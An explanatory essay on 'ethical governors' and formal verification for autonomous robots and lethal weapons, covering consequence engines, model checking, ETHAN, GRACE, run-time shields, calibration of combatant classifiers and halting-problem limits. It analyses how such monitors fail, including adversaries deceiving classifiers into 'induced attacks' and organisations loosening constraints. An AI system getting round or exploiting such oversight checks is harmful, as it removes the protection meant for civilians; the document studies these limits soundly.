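Winfield's team tested the engine on e-pucks, small and simple robots, with other e-pucks standing in for humans. With one "human", the robot got in its way in time on every run, and the "human" used its own collision avoidance to turn aside. With two, the robot rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results depended on noise, which "human" moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both.

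The program on the e-pucks combined its measures of danger and progress in a weighted sum, so the choice of weights can determine what the robot does. Suppose that driving on lets the human fall (a harm of 10) and leaves the robot safe (0), while blocking the human's path causes a collision that harms both (4 each). With equal weights, the total harm is 8 for blocking and 10 for driving on, so the robot blocks the path. If a programmer doubles the weight on harm to the robot, the total for blocking rises to 12 and the robot drives on.

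A later version by Vanderelst and Winfield ran on a humanoid robot and repeated its predictions every few seconds. It penalized violations of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, with the largest penalty for harm to a human. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, warns that a typing mistake in such code could reverse the robot's priorities and still be valid code. For example, a missing minus sign would turn the largest penalty into the largest reward.

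### The robot, the human and the hole

Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine so that they could check it with a model checker, a program that searches every reachable state of a system for violations of a stated property. Their model checker runs the actual Java program through all its possible executions, which avoids the risk that a separate mathematical model differs from the code.

They replaced the weighted sum with a strict order. The engine first keeps the actions with the lowest total harm score for humans. Among those, it keeps the actions with the lowest harm score for the robot. The robot then picks whichever remaining action takes it closest to its goal. Under this rule, no amount of harm to the robot can outweigh a difference in harm to humans.

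The test world was a grid of 5 × 5 squares with the hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The checker confirmed that the robot always reaches its goal. It couldn't confirm that the humans never fall in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the human it needs to reach. Dennis and colleagues therefore checked a narrower property for each human:

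□((in danger ∧ safe path to the human) → □¬(in the hole))

The symbol □ means "always". The property is that if a human is in danger at any point and the robot has a safe path to that human, the human never falls in. The printed formula has a bracket in a different place, which weakens the claim, but the explanation beside it suggests this reading. The property held for both humans.

Dennis and colleagues then exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. They found that human 1 never falls into the hole, and that human 2 falls in with a probability of 0.71875. Human 2's falls don't violate the property, which applies only when there is a safe path. The robot's first move always takes it to a far corner, the closest it can safely get to its goal, before either human is in danger. When both humans then approach the hole, the hole is between the robot and human 2, so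 there is no safe path.

The sequence gap therefore appears even in this tiny world, where a harmless first move leaves the robot unable to help later. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this happens because the engine simulates only a single action. It can't detect that an action may lead to a situation where every later option is unethical.

They also checked the engine without the grid. It had to choose among four unnamed actions, and the checker assigned each action every possible combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides, the robot collides. That gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations for one action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four. The engine never selected an action that would put the human in the hole unless every other action would too. It selected an action that would make the robot fall only if each alternative would also make the robot fall, or would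 make the human fall or collide.

This establishes that the ranking follows the intended priorities whatever the predictions are, but not that the predictions are right. The check also included at most one human collision per action, although the engine adds up the harm to all humans. With the original scores, bumping into three people would score 12 and letting somebody fall into the hole would score 10, so the engine would let the person fall.

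### The least bad plan for an aircraft

Dennis and others applied a similar idea to uncrewed aircraft in a system called ETHAN. Dennis and Fisher explain that ETHAN assumes the aircraft's normal procedures are already acceptable, and takes over the ethical reasoning in exceptional circumstances. A planner proposes several plans and labels each with any principles it would violate, such as the rules against hitting people or other aircraft, or the Rules of the Air. ETHAN then ranks the plans using a policy for that kind of situation.

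If an aircraft has lost its engine, for example, it may have to choose between landing on a busy road and gliding past another aircraft on the wrong side. Passing on the wrong side breaks the Rules of the Air, but a sensible policy would rank it above landing on the road. The model checker verified that ETHAN selects a plan that violates a principle only when every other available plan is worse.

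Nallur objects that this method assumes a single foreseen context and only one possible plan. The point about plans is hard to reconcile with Dennis and Fisher's account, in which ETHAN compares several. The point about context is stronger, because somebody has to write the policy for each kind of emergency in advance. The proof also assumes that the planner's labels are correct. If the planner fails to detect that a plan would hit people, the plan gets no label and ranks first.

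### What carries over to weapons

None of these experiments involved lethal force. The proof about the engine's ranking would still hold if one of the four actions were a shot, because the checker never used the actions' names. But any list of scores has a lowest one, so the engine always returns at least one action, however bad. An armed robot that predicted slightly less harm from an unlawful shot than from its other options would fire. A designer could prevent this by having the filter g remove forbidden shots before the engine ranks the remaining actions, which would always include the null response.

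The ranking would need more work for an armed robot, which has to distinguish between civilians, fighters and its own side. In the hole case, it distinguishes only between humans and robots. Dennis and colleagues note that their engine rates an outcome as equally bad in every context. But the laws of war tolerate different amounts of civilian harm depending on the military advantage.

People under fire would also be harder to predict than an e-puck that plays a human and heads steadily for the hole, because they may run, freeze or mislead the robot on purpose. A simulation that gets their movements wrong can rank the robot's possible actions in the wrong order.

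### Rules of the form "never X after Y"

A temporal property is a statement about a whole run of a system, including the order of events in it. "Never X after Y" is a common form, and temporal logic writes it as

□(Y → □¬X)

If Y is the promise of safety at the gate and X is a shot at the man who heard it, the property fails in the run where the depot robot shoots him but holds in the run with the second fighter, who heard no promise. A temporal property can therefore distinguish the two cases that g must treat alike.

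As it stands, the rule protects the man for ever, even if he later attacks the depot. A better version ends the protection when the robot openly withdraws its promise:

□(promise → (¬shot W withdrawal))

Here W ("weak until") means that there is no shot before the withdrawal, and no shot at all if the withdrawal never comes.

A monitor can enforce this rule while the robot is running, with one bit of memory for each person. The robot's promise sets the bit, a withdrawal clears it, and the monitor blocks any shot at that person while the bit is set. In effect, g receives the memory as a third input, and the proof that it returns only permissible responses still works. The robot still has to recognise the man at the gate as the one who heard the promise, which may be difficult ten minutes later at night.

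Designers can also check a temporal property before deployment, on every possible run of the system. The main obstacle is then the rapid growth in the number of states, which computer scientists call state explosion. On the 5 × 5 grid, a robot and two people can occupy 25³ = 15,625 combinations of squares. With ten people there are 25¹¹, about 2.4 × 10¹⁵, and one bit of memory for each person multiplies that by 1,024.

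Real positions are continuous, so the number of states is infinite. Dennis and colleagues therefore used a grid and couldn't reproduce the e-puck experiment exactly. Larger squares reduce the number of states but lose detail. Two targets in the same 100-metre-wide square might be 60 and 120 metres from a clinic. If the law forbids shots at targets within 100 metres of a clinic, the checker must treat both as too close or risk approving an unlawful shot.

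*Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) applies the same idea to controllers that are neural networks. The researchers divided the vehicle's possible states into cells and its controllers into 240 groups. For each cell, an algorithm picks a group of controllers that suits the task, and a neural network from that group drives the vehicle. They tested the method in simulation and on a robotic vehicle. Nobody has to inspect the network's internal workings, as long as the network stays within its group and the cells represent the real vehicle accurately.

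### Shields and GRACE

A monitor that checks only the next action may react too late. Suppose a fixed-wing drone must not enter the airspace over a hospital, and its tightest turn has a radius of 300 metres. If it is 200 metres from the boundary and heading straight for it, the next metre of flight is still permissible, but no turn can keep the drone out. A run-time shield, a technique from machine learning, uses a model of the surroundings to work out the states from which the robot can still comply. It blocks any action that would take the robot out of those states, so it would make the drone turn at 300 metres. The shield works with any controller, including a learned one, but engineers need a model of the surroundings to build it, and state explosion limits how detailed that model can be.

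Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose a governor that could use such a shield. GRACE splits the decision among three modules:

- The Moral Module works out which types of action are permitted, using rules that link facts to actions and priorities between the rules.
- The Decision-Making Module, which can be almost any AI agent, picks a specific action that serves its goal.
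- The Guard blocks the action if it doesn't fit any permitted type.

A type of action in GRACE describes a whole sequence of actions and the states they lead to, and Jahn and colleagues suggest writing it in temporal logic. "Bring the man in safely" could be such a type, and shooting him inside the gate wouldn't fit it. In principle, GRACE therefore addresses the sequence gap directly. But when the surroundings are unpredictable, it is hard to tell whether a single next step fits a type that covers many steps. Jahn and colleagues concede that this check may be "probabilistic at best".

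The worked example is an AI therapist. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The system does nothing because it has a rule to protect private data, including his location. A human adviser tells it that it should have reported the risk, and the Moral Module adds a rule to report foreseeable harm, which takes priority over privacy. Next time, the patient also asks the system not to intervene. The rules don't rank his wish against the duty to report, so the Moral Module permits either option and the AI agent chooses. If the agent chooses to report by telephone, the Guard can reject a call to a non-emergency number.

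Two features of this example would be worrying in a weapon. The system learns the missing rule only after making the mistake, and when rules conflict, the decision passes to the agent that the governor is supposed to control. In Arkin's model, by contrast, prohibitions always override obligations.

GRACE is mostly a proposal so far. It has two proof-of-concept implementations, one for a learned controller and one for a language model, and a full implementation is under way. Writing the action types in a temporal language and automatically generating the Guard's monitor from them are future work.

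### The cumulative signal in "mechanical conscience"

*Mechanical Conscience* claims to regulate whole trajectories, meaning a system's states and actions over time, instead of single actions. Its filter sits between a controller and the actuators, as the governor does. If the controller proposes the action u₀, the filter chooses the action u that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + ηΨ(u)

The first term measures how far u departs from the proposal. Ψ is the weighted total of all rule violations, and η sets how heavily they count.

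The filter reduces violations but doesn't always remove them. Suppose a controller proposes to drive 1 metre per second over a speed limit, and Ψ is the excess speed e that the filter allows. The filter minimises (1 − e)² + ηe. With η = 1, the minimum is at e = 0.5, so the robot still breaks the limit. This may suit the softer norms the paper covers, such as fairness and privacy. For a gun, let 1 stand for firing and 0 for holding fire. The quantity to be minimised is then (0 − 1)² = 1 if the filter blocks a proposed shot and ηΨ if it allows the shot, so an unlawful shot goes ahead whenever ηΨ is less than 1.

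The cumulative signal, "mechanical guilt", adds up the violations:

G_T = D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … + γᵀD_T

D_t is the violation at step t, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The sum can reveal a system that repeatedly commits small violations. But it doesn't close the gap that Arkin described, because if every step satisfies the rules, every D_t is zero and so is G_T. When the depot robot promises safety and then shoots, its guilt G_T is zero unless one of the rules already refers to the earlier promise.

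The discount also makes the guilt total less useful as a record of violations. With γ = 0.9, a violation at step 50 counts for about 0.5 per cent as much as the same violation at the start. The paper's long-term goal, called "resonant dependability", is for expected guilt to approach zero over time. Because no term in the sum is negative, the total can never fall, so a system can meet this goal only if its expected violations are zero from the first step.

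The paper proves three modest results, none of which shows that the system will obey its rules. First, Ψ is zero exactly when the action satisfies all the rules. Second, under mild mathematical conditions, the filter always has a best action to choose. Third, if a planner maximises reward minus a penalty for violations, a larger penalty never increases the expected guilt.

The main simulation put four agents in a shared space, each heading for its own goal, for 200 episodes:

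| Rules in the filter | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| Each agent's own rules | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Also rules for each pair of agents | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| Also a rule for the whole group | 2.4% | 91.5% |

Checking each agent separately barely helped, because the danger came from how their paths crossed. A swarm of armed drones would have the same problem if each had its own governor and none accounted for the others' attacks. The paper calls its evaluation illustrative and leaves tests on physical robots and comparisons with shields and ethical governors for future work.

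### A governor that is itself learned

GRACE keeps its moral rules in symbols that people can read. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, instead let a neural network make the moral judgement. Their governor for a robot arm reads a written description of a task, and a small language model estimates the probability p that the task is unsafe. The governor then computes a risk score:

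R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V

U is the model's uncertainty, and V is the variance of its two probabilities, p and 1 − p. If R reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task.

The two extra terms, U and V, do not change what the governor can decide. With only two classes, U is the smaller of p and 1 − p, and V grows with the distance of p from 0.5. Both depend only on p, and R rises whenever p rises, so any threshold on R is equivalent to some threshold on p. The symbolic part of this governor is therefore equivalent to a single cut-off, much like Arkin's τ, except that it applies to a moral judgement as well as to what the robot detects.

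The model correctly classified about 73% of the descriptions held back from training. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unsafe cases, or about a third, and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones. Its loss on these descriptions rose from about 0.55 to 1.75 during training, a sign that it was memorising examples. The governor misses unsafe cases more often than it wrongly flags acceptable ones, which makes it hard to accept Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut's description of it as a conservative safety filter.

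They list formal compliance conditions among their contributions, but their method consists of the classifier, the score and the threshold. They tested it only in simulation. The governor judges each task separately, using only its text, so it could approve "open the gas tap" and, ten minutes later, "light the candle", even though the two together could cause an explosion.

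## What the formal guarantee covers and what it leaves out

The proof that the filter g lets through only permissible responses depends on conditions that are hard to meet in war. The robot has to perceive its situation correctly, and the constraint set C has to forbid everything the law forbids. The software has to be able to work out which constraints apply, and doing nothing has to be acceptable. The rival designs rely on most of these conditions too, because a theorem prover or a mission graph works from the same kind of reports about people and places.

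### How often the robot would be wrong about people

If the other conditions hold, g can permit an unlawful shot only when the robot has misperceived something. The share of shots that are unlawful therefore can't exceed the share based on misperception. But the share based on misperception can be large, even when the perception software scores well in tests.

Suppose the depot robot sees 10,000 people over several weeks, and 500 of them are combatants. The classifier correctly flags 95% of the combatants and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It therefore flags 475 combatants and 190 other people, so about 29% of the 665 people it flags are not combatants.

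The same classifier gives very different results in other places:

| Combatants among the people in view | Combatants flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who aren't combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 160 | 8% |
| 5% | 475 | 190 | 29% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 68% |

A commander who knows only the 95% and the 2% can't tell how often the robot would shoot the wrong person, because that also depends on who will be there.

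In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) argued that robots couldn't separate combatants from civilians well enough to satisfy the law, particularly in an insurgency. He thought that cameras, lasers and infrared sensors might detect a human but could reveal little else. He also described the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that loiters over an area and dives on any radar that its database doesn't list as friendly. The Harpy can't distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

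His account of the sensors is now dated. Two years later, Musandu (2014) cited a system that recognised objects from 20,000 categories with 15.8% accuracy, and machine vision has improved greatly since then. The Harpy example is less dated, because the weapon can classify the radar correctly and still lack the fact that matters to whether it should attack.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that telling a fearful civilian from a threatening combatant requires understanding people's intentions, and that a robot could not do this. For example, a woman who runs towards the depot fence in the dark may be attacking the depot or fleeing from someone else. But a soldier can't observe her intentions either, and has to infer them from how she moves, what she carries and what she shouts. The argument shows that a classifier for rifles and uniforms wouldn't be enough, but not that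 software could never make the same inferences as the soldier.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin counts recognising people who are out of the fight among the remaining "profound technological challenges". He argues that a robot can hold fire when it is unsure, which answers part of the objection as long as the robot's certainty λ is low when it is likely to be wrong.

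### What a calibrated certainty would promise

A certainty is calibrated if it matches how often the robot is right. Of the people the robot labels (combatant, 0.92), 92% should be combatants. With a calibrated λ and a threshold τ of 0.90, non-combatants would make up at most a tenth of the people who pass the threshold, averaged over many cases.

A calibrated λ would also reflect how common combatants are. If they make up 5% of the people in view, a flag from the example classifier is right 71% of the time, so the robot should report (combatant, 0.71), and a firing behaviour with τ = 0.90 returns ø. If half the people in view are combatants, the same flag is right 98% of the time and passes the threshold.

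However, the law protects individuals, and calibration only guarantees that λ is accurate on average. Suppose the robot labels 1,000 people (combatant, 0.92), and 920 of them are combatants. Of these 1,000 people, 900 wear uniforms, and 891 of those in uniform are combatants. The other 100 are men carrying long tools, and only 29 of them are combatants. Across all 1,000 people λ is calibrated, but the robot is wrong about 71% of the men with tools. Engineers can calibrate λ separately for each group, but only if they think of the group beforehand.

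Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but doesn't define doubt as a number. Setting the threshold at 0.90 means deciding that a one-in-ten chance of shooting a civilian is not enough doubt to hold fire.

The guarantee also fails if the population changes, even if the software doesn't and g works as designed. Suppose engineers calibrated the robot on recordings from a battlefield where half the people were combatants, and a commander then sends it to a town where 5% are. The robot still reports 0.98 for each person it flags, although only 71% of them are now combatants. Everyone it flags passes the threshold, so 29% of the people who pass are non-combatants, rather than the guaranteed 10% or less.

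Staff could correct λ if they knew the share of combatants in the town, but that share differs from street to street and rises as families leave. The correction also assumes that the classifier's error rates hold in the town. If many local farmers carry long tools and the classifier wrongly flags 6% of non-combatants instead of 2%, it flags 570 of them along with the 475 combatants, so more than half the people it flags are non-combatants.

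Deliberate deception is worse because the enemy chooses which errors the robot makes. Sharkey mentions British teenagers who defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. Fighters could also make a school bus resemble a military vehicle, so that the robot attacks it and the robot's owners take the blame. Musandu calls attacks that result from deception or tampering "induced attacks" and warns that designers must anticipate them.

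Soldiers can be fooled too, but if every robot in a fleet runs the same classifier, a trick that fools one will probably fool all of them until engineers update the software.

### Writing the law as constraints

Even a robot with perfect perception needs constraints that capture the law. In his chapter for UNODA, Arkin lists the reasons such constraints are difficult to write. Ethical rules are usually abstract, and their conditions are open to interpretation. The actions they call for can be vague too, so even when a rule clearly applies, it may not specify what the robot should do. Rules also conflict, often with no clear resolution.

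Surrender is a relatively easy case. Additional Protocol I protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he doesn't fight or try to escape. A programmer might write this as "rifle on the ground and both hands raised". That rule misses a man who waves a white shirt, and it could protect a man who has put down his rifle to throw a grenade. Musandu proposes instead that the weapon demand surrender, then track anyone who complies but not attack him. This gives the robot something definite to look for, but it doesn't help a man who is deaf, doesn't understand the language or is unconscious.

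A robot could reduce these errors by treating any doubtful sign as a surrender. The worst result is the loss of a machine if the robot is guarding only itself, but if it is guarding a village, fighters who learned the rule could fake a surrender to get past it.

Direct participation in hostilities is harder to judge. Civilians lose their protection from attack only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and the protocol doesn't define a direct part. A civilian who shoots at soldiers is clearly taking a direct part, and a worker in a distant shell factory is not. It is less clear whether a driver who carries shells from a store to a gun crew is doing so, or whether a farmer who plants bombs at night is still doing so while he ploughs his field by day.

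The certainty λ can't represent this problem because it measures only certainty about facts. The robot could identify the driver, his cargo and his destination with complete certainty, and it could still be unclear whether the law allows an attack on him. The model has no way to represent that legal uncertainty, because each constraint either applies or doesn't. Sharkey makes the related objection that a programmer needs a definition of "civilian" that a computer can use, but the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who isn't a combatant.

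The best reply is that C can be stricter than the law, as long as it forbids everything the law forbids. A programmer could leave out the driver and the farmer and write obligations only for clear cases, such as enemy soldiers in uniform who are firing. Arkin's closed-world rule would then stop the robot from attacking anyone else. The programmer would not need a complete definition of direct participation, but the robot would be unable to attack many lawful targets and would still have to recognise surrender.

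Proportionality is harder to formalize than the other rules. Sharkey separates an "easy" problem from a "hard" one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that cause the least collateral damage, and he notes that the US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". If there are 200 children in a school near the target, such software might find an attack that kills 50 of them instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, which means weighing those deaths against the military advantage.

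The governor's search for a weapon and a release point addresses the easy problem. The hard problem is weighing civilian harm against military necessity, and for that the governor relies on a level of necessity that a person sets before the mission, which can go out of date. Suppose staff give a bridge the highest level in the morning because they expect enemy tanks to cross it that night. By evening the tanks have turned back and the bridge hardly matters, but the drone is still allowed to cause high collateral damage to destroy it. Staff could have the level expire after an hour. They could also permit only attacks with no expected civilian harm, which would avoid the weighing but rule out most attacks in a town.

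Nallur concludes that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to judge whether a response is proportional. Arkin's prototype is consistent with this conclusion, since it compares two numbers that people have supplied or defined.

Sharkey's criticism of the governor itself is partly right. He calls it a "back-end system" that depends on information from other systems that don't yet exist and has no sensors to tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank, which is accurate for the prototype. He overstates the case when he writes that it has no inference engine, because the prototype's constraint interpreter does draw conclusions from assertions. But those inferences are very simple and don't include the common-sense reasoning he has in mind.

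He also objects to the names researchers give to parts of their programs, which he calls "wishful mnemonics", a term from Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale. McDermott suggested replacing a label such as "UNDERSTAND" with "G0034" and asking whether the program still seems to understand anything. The name of the governor's assertion TargetDiscriminated suggests that somebody has solved the problem of identifying the target. If the assertion were called G0034, a reader would see only a value that another program has set to true.

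### Matthias's case against the governor

Andreas Matthias, the philosopher who described the responsibility gap, thinks the concept of an ethical governor is unsound. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he calls existing attempts to handle robot morality with algorithms "both misleading and dangerous".

One of his objections concerns the comparison with James Watt's steam engine. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work because it keeps the engine from destroying itself. An army wants to win, and an impartial check on its weapons will sometimes help the enemy. *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* argues that this clash of interests makes effective control impossible in Arkin's design. "Impossible" seems too strong, since armies do sometimes restrain themselves even when this puts them at a disadvantage. But the objection identifies a real weakness, because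 the organisation that writes C, sets τ and chooses the damage limits also gains from making them lax, and the proof holds whether C is lax or strict.

Matthias also objects that Arkin's governor models ethics as a feedback loop, which corrects deviations from a reference action and leaves out conscience and dissent. The feedback objection applies more to the metaphor than to the program. Watt's governor measures a steam engine's speed and adjusts the steam, while Arkin's checks an attack before it happens and either allows or stops it.

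The omission of dissent is more serious. In the German interview *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Matthias told Reisener and Lehr that people can refuse immoral orders, as some did under the Nazis and during the Arab Spring. The governor can refuse an order only if it violates C. A government that wanted to shoot protesters could remove the constraint that protects them, whereas soldiers might still refuse, whatever their written orders said. Arkin's comparison between robots and soldiers concentrates on soldiers who behave worse than their orders require, but a complete comparison would also count those who behave better.

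In the same interview, Matthias argues that rules of engagement are unsuitable as moral instructions because they can contradict each other. He uses the rules for the war in Kosovo, taken from Arkin's book, as an example. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, but another makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target if it flies within enemy territory. On Matthias's reading, the second rule would include an airliner controlled by the enemy's civil aviation authority.

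The contradiction is less serious for Arkin's model than Matthias suggests. In that model, prohibitions override obligations, so the rule protecting civilian objects would stop an attack on an airliner, provided the radar or another source had identified it as civilian.

Matthias also asks who checks the code. Military officials write the rules of engagement in secret, and neither the public nor the enemy can inspect the program that applies them. He wants independent third parties to design such programs under democratic control. Armies have good reasons to keep mission orders secret, but the standing prohibitions come from public treaties, so publishing their logical forms would reveal much less. Lawyers outside the military could then check, for instance, whether the cemetery rule forbids what the treaty forbids.

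### Arkin's standard of comparison

Arkin replies to such objections that a robot doesn't need all of a person's moral faculties to meet his standard, which is to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do without doing its mission worse. The standard applies only under narrow and highly specific conditions, which he calls "bounded morality". He considers it attainable, but "not soon and not easily". In his 2017 chapter for UNODA, he estimated that ethical autonomy was probably a decade or two away from the battlefield, or between 2027 and 2037.

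Narrow missions make several of these problems smaller. If a robot fights only against a regular army in open country, half or more of the people in view might be combatants, and the error rate in the earlier example falls from 29% to 2%. Uniforms make it easier to tell who is directly participating in hostilities, and there may be few civilians to weigh when judging proportionality. But it is hard to keep a mission narrow once it starts. Refugees may walk onto the battlefield, and the robot has to detect that conditions no longer match the ones its engineers planned for.

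A proof about g doesn't settle the comparison with soldiers either, because a robot's errors of perception could outweigh everything it gains from having no anger or fear.

Arkin sees no fundamental scientific barrier and notes that people once doubted supersonic aircraft and submarines. Sharkey suspects that human-level discrimination may be computationally intractable, though he concedes that an unexpected breakthrough could prove him wrong. Neither has a proof. They disagree less in practice, because neither position would allow armies to deploy the prototype. Arkin supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, while Sharkey wants a permanent ban.

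### A question no algorithm can always answer

Sharkey's suspicion about intractability is informal. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) use a series of trolley problems to prove a limit on what any computer can decide.

In the first scenario, a trolley is heading for a group of children and can only be diverted towards some workmen, so there is no good option. In the second, a villainess is ready to send the trolley towards the workmen, and you can stop her only by shooting her. You don't know that she is about to change her mind. In another version, she pulls the lever, but the switch has rusted and won't move. In both versions of the second scenario, the right choice is not to shoot, but neither a person nor a robot could know this.

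In the last problem, a villainess who claims to have reformed has written deterministic software for a new automatic trolley switch and handed over the complete source code. A robot must release her if the software never directs a trolley onto a track where people are working, and keep her in custody if some sequence of input signals would make it do so. There is always one right answer, and the robot has all the information needed to determine it, but Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always find it.

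The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a program H could, a programmer could write another program, Z, that takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. If H outputs yes, Z goes into an endless loop. If H outputs no, Z stops. When Z is run on its own code, H's output is wrong in both cases. If Z stops, H must have output no, and if Z runs forever, H must have output yes. So H can't exist.

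Englert and colleagues then turn any halting question into a question about the switch. Take any program M and any input y. The switch software works like this:

1. It receives a signal of length n.
2. It runs M on y for n steps.
3. If M stops within those n steps, the software goes to line i, which sends the trolley towards the workmen.
4. Otherwise, it sets the safe track and finishes.

If M stops after 5,000 steps, any signal of length 5,000 or more is dangerous, but if M never stops, no signal is dangerous. The software can therefore reach line i if and only if M eventually stops. A robot that could always determine whether line i is reachable could solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

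The software itself always finishes quickly, in time at most c × n + c for some constant c, so the difficulty remains even if the robot accepts only software that never gets stuck in a loop.

M could be a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and mathematicians have not proved or disproved it in more than 250 years. The robot would have to determine whether the conjecture is true to decide whether to release the engineer.

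In the military version, terrorists have been hacking convoys of self-driving vehicles and causing crashes that kill hundreds of people, so drones land on the convoys and inspect the autopilots. A drone must use lethal force if the autopilot's program is malicious and must not use it otherwise. The same proof shows that, in some cases, any such drone will make the wrong choice or never reach a decision.

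The result doesn't show how common those cases are. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that such cases may be rare and artificial, and explain that "most" programs is hard to define when there are infinitely many. They also make no claim about whether people could do better. The proof allows signals of any length, while a real switch has limited memory and so finitely many states. A checker could in principle examine them all, but a controller with only one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible memory states.

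The theorem does not affect the proof about g, because Arkin's governor never has to determine what another program might do. It evaluates a finite list of true-or-false conditions, which always takes a finite time. The theorem would matter if a constraint did depend on another program's behavior, such as "attack only vehicles whose software is malicious". It also applies to the robot's own software, because no general method can take an arbitrary control program and always determine whether it could ever fire at a protected person.

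### Refusing to fire when undecided

The result only partly applies to a drone that holds fire until it has proved an autopilot malicious. Such a drone can test signals of length 1, then length 2, and so on. This search eventually finds a dangerous signal if the software is malicious; otherwise it never ends, and the drone never fires. Assuming it had read the code correctly, the drone would therefore never attack a harmless convoy, which satisfies Arkin's condition because that condition forbids only impermissible shots.

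Under this guarantee, some malicious convoys still get through. The search has no time limit, but a convoy travelling at 100 km/h reaches the next town in a few minutes. An attacker could hide the dangerous behaviour behind a 64-bit code. A drone that tried a billion codes a second would need up to 585 years to find the right one, unless it found a faster method by analysing the program.

If the law required proof of harmlessness before a shot, a robot might have to prove that a missile's guidance software could never steer it into a hospital. Testing signals one by one can find a fault but can't prove that there is none. The robot would never find a proof for some safe missiles, so it would never fire them.

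Manufacturers can avoid much of this problem by writing software that they know how to prove correct. Englert and colleagues recommend that regulators require the producer of an intelligent machine to supply a specification, the software and a machine-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking a proof always takes a finite time, even though finding one may not. A regulator could refuse any weapon that came without a proof. Some safe designs would be refused under this rule, and their makers would have to rewrite them.

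Englert and colleagues also worry that governments could misuse the theorem by excusing a war crime as a "*provably* unavoidable exception". That would be a poor excuse, because the theorem doesn't imply that a robot must shoot when it can't decide, or that a commander must deploy it.

### When holding fire costs lives

The proof about g treats the null response ø as permissible by definition, but that doesn't make ø harmless.

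Suppose the depot robot also guards the clinic, and its constraint set forbids firing at anyone within 100 metres of the building. A gunman walks in and starts shooting patients. The robot identifies him with a certainty of 0.99 and has a clear line of fire, but the governor suppresses every shot the controller proposes, and the gunman carries on. Throughout, g meets its guarantee, even though the rule meant to protect the patients stops the robot from saving them.

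A programmer could add an exception for anyone who is shooting at patients. But if the clinic's guard returns fire, the robot has to work out which of the two armed men is attacking the patients. Two officers could use the override to allow the shot, if they respond in time. The robot could also sound a siren or drive between the gunman and the patients, which the model permits but doesn't require.

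The legal defence of ø is that the laws of war mostly limit attacks and seldom require one, so a robot that holds fire will rarely break them. Many people also think that killing someone by mistake is morally worse than failing to prevent a killing. These arguments support a preference for holding fire, but not the stronger assumption that holding fire is always acceptable. A peacekeeping force with orders to protect civilians couldn't use a robot that stood by whenever a case was unclear.

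Arkin's standard also rules out unlimited caution, because he wants robots to follow the law better than soldiers without doing their missions worse. Musandu warns that a governor with badly chosen constraints could become a "choke" that blocks many legitimate actions and makes the weapon useless to an army. Commanders would then have a strong reason to relax the constraints, which is the conflict of interest Matthias describes.

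For some weapons, even ø can be lethal. A loitering drone with an explosive warhead eventually runs out of fuel and comes down somewhere. One of Musandu's rules has a weapon destroy itself if it can no longer move, which could kill people if it happened over a market. The designer has to reserve enough fuel for the drone to reach empty ground, but an engine failure could still leave the drone with no harmless option. In that case the proof fails, because there is no permissible response for g to return.

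### What testing could add

A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including cases nobody has tested. Tests can check those assumptions, for example by measuring how often the robot mistakes a civilian for a combatant.

The amount of testing needed depends on how rare the error has to be. If a robot makes the wrong decision in 1% of cases, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent trials without a mistake (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). So after 299 trials with no errors, testers could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it was below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 error-free trials. These figures hold only if the trials resemble the real mission, with the same mix of people and the same kinds of deception, so trials on an empty range would show very little about how the robot would perform in a town.

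DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to produce benchmarks of this kind for how ethically difficult a proposed use of autonomy is and how ready a system is to perform it. Measuring the two separately is useful because a score of 98% means more in a crowded street than on the open sea. The rating scheme that Arkin, Wagner and colleagues proposed could be one such benchmark.

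In December 2024, DARPA announced that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). One team consists of researchers at Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). COVAR, a Virginia company, has an $8 million contract. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing* reports that the programme is also meant to create an "ethical autonomy language" that testers can use to describe how difficult a situation is.

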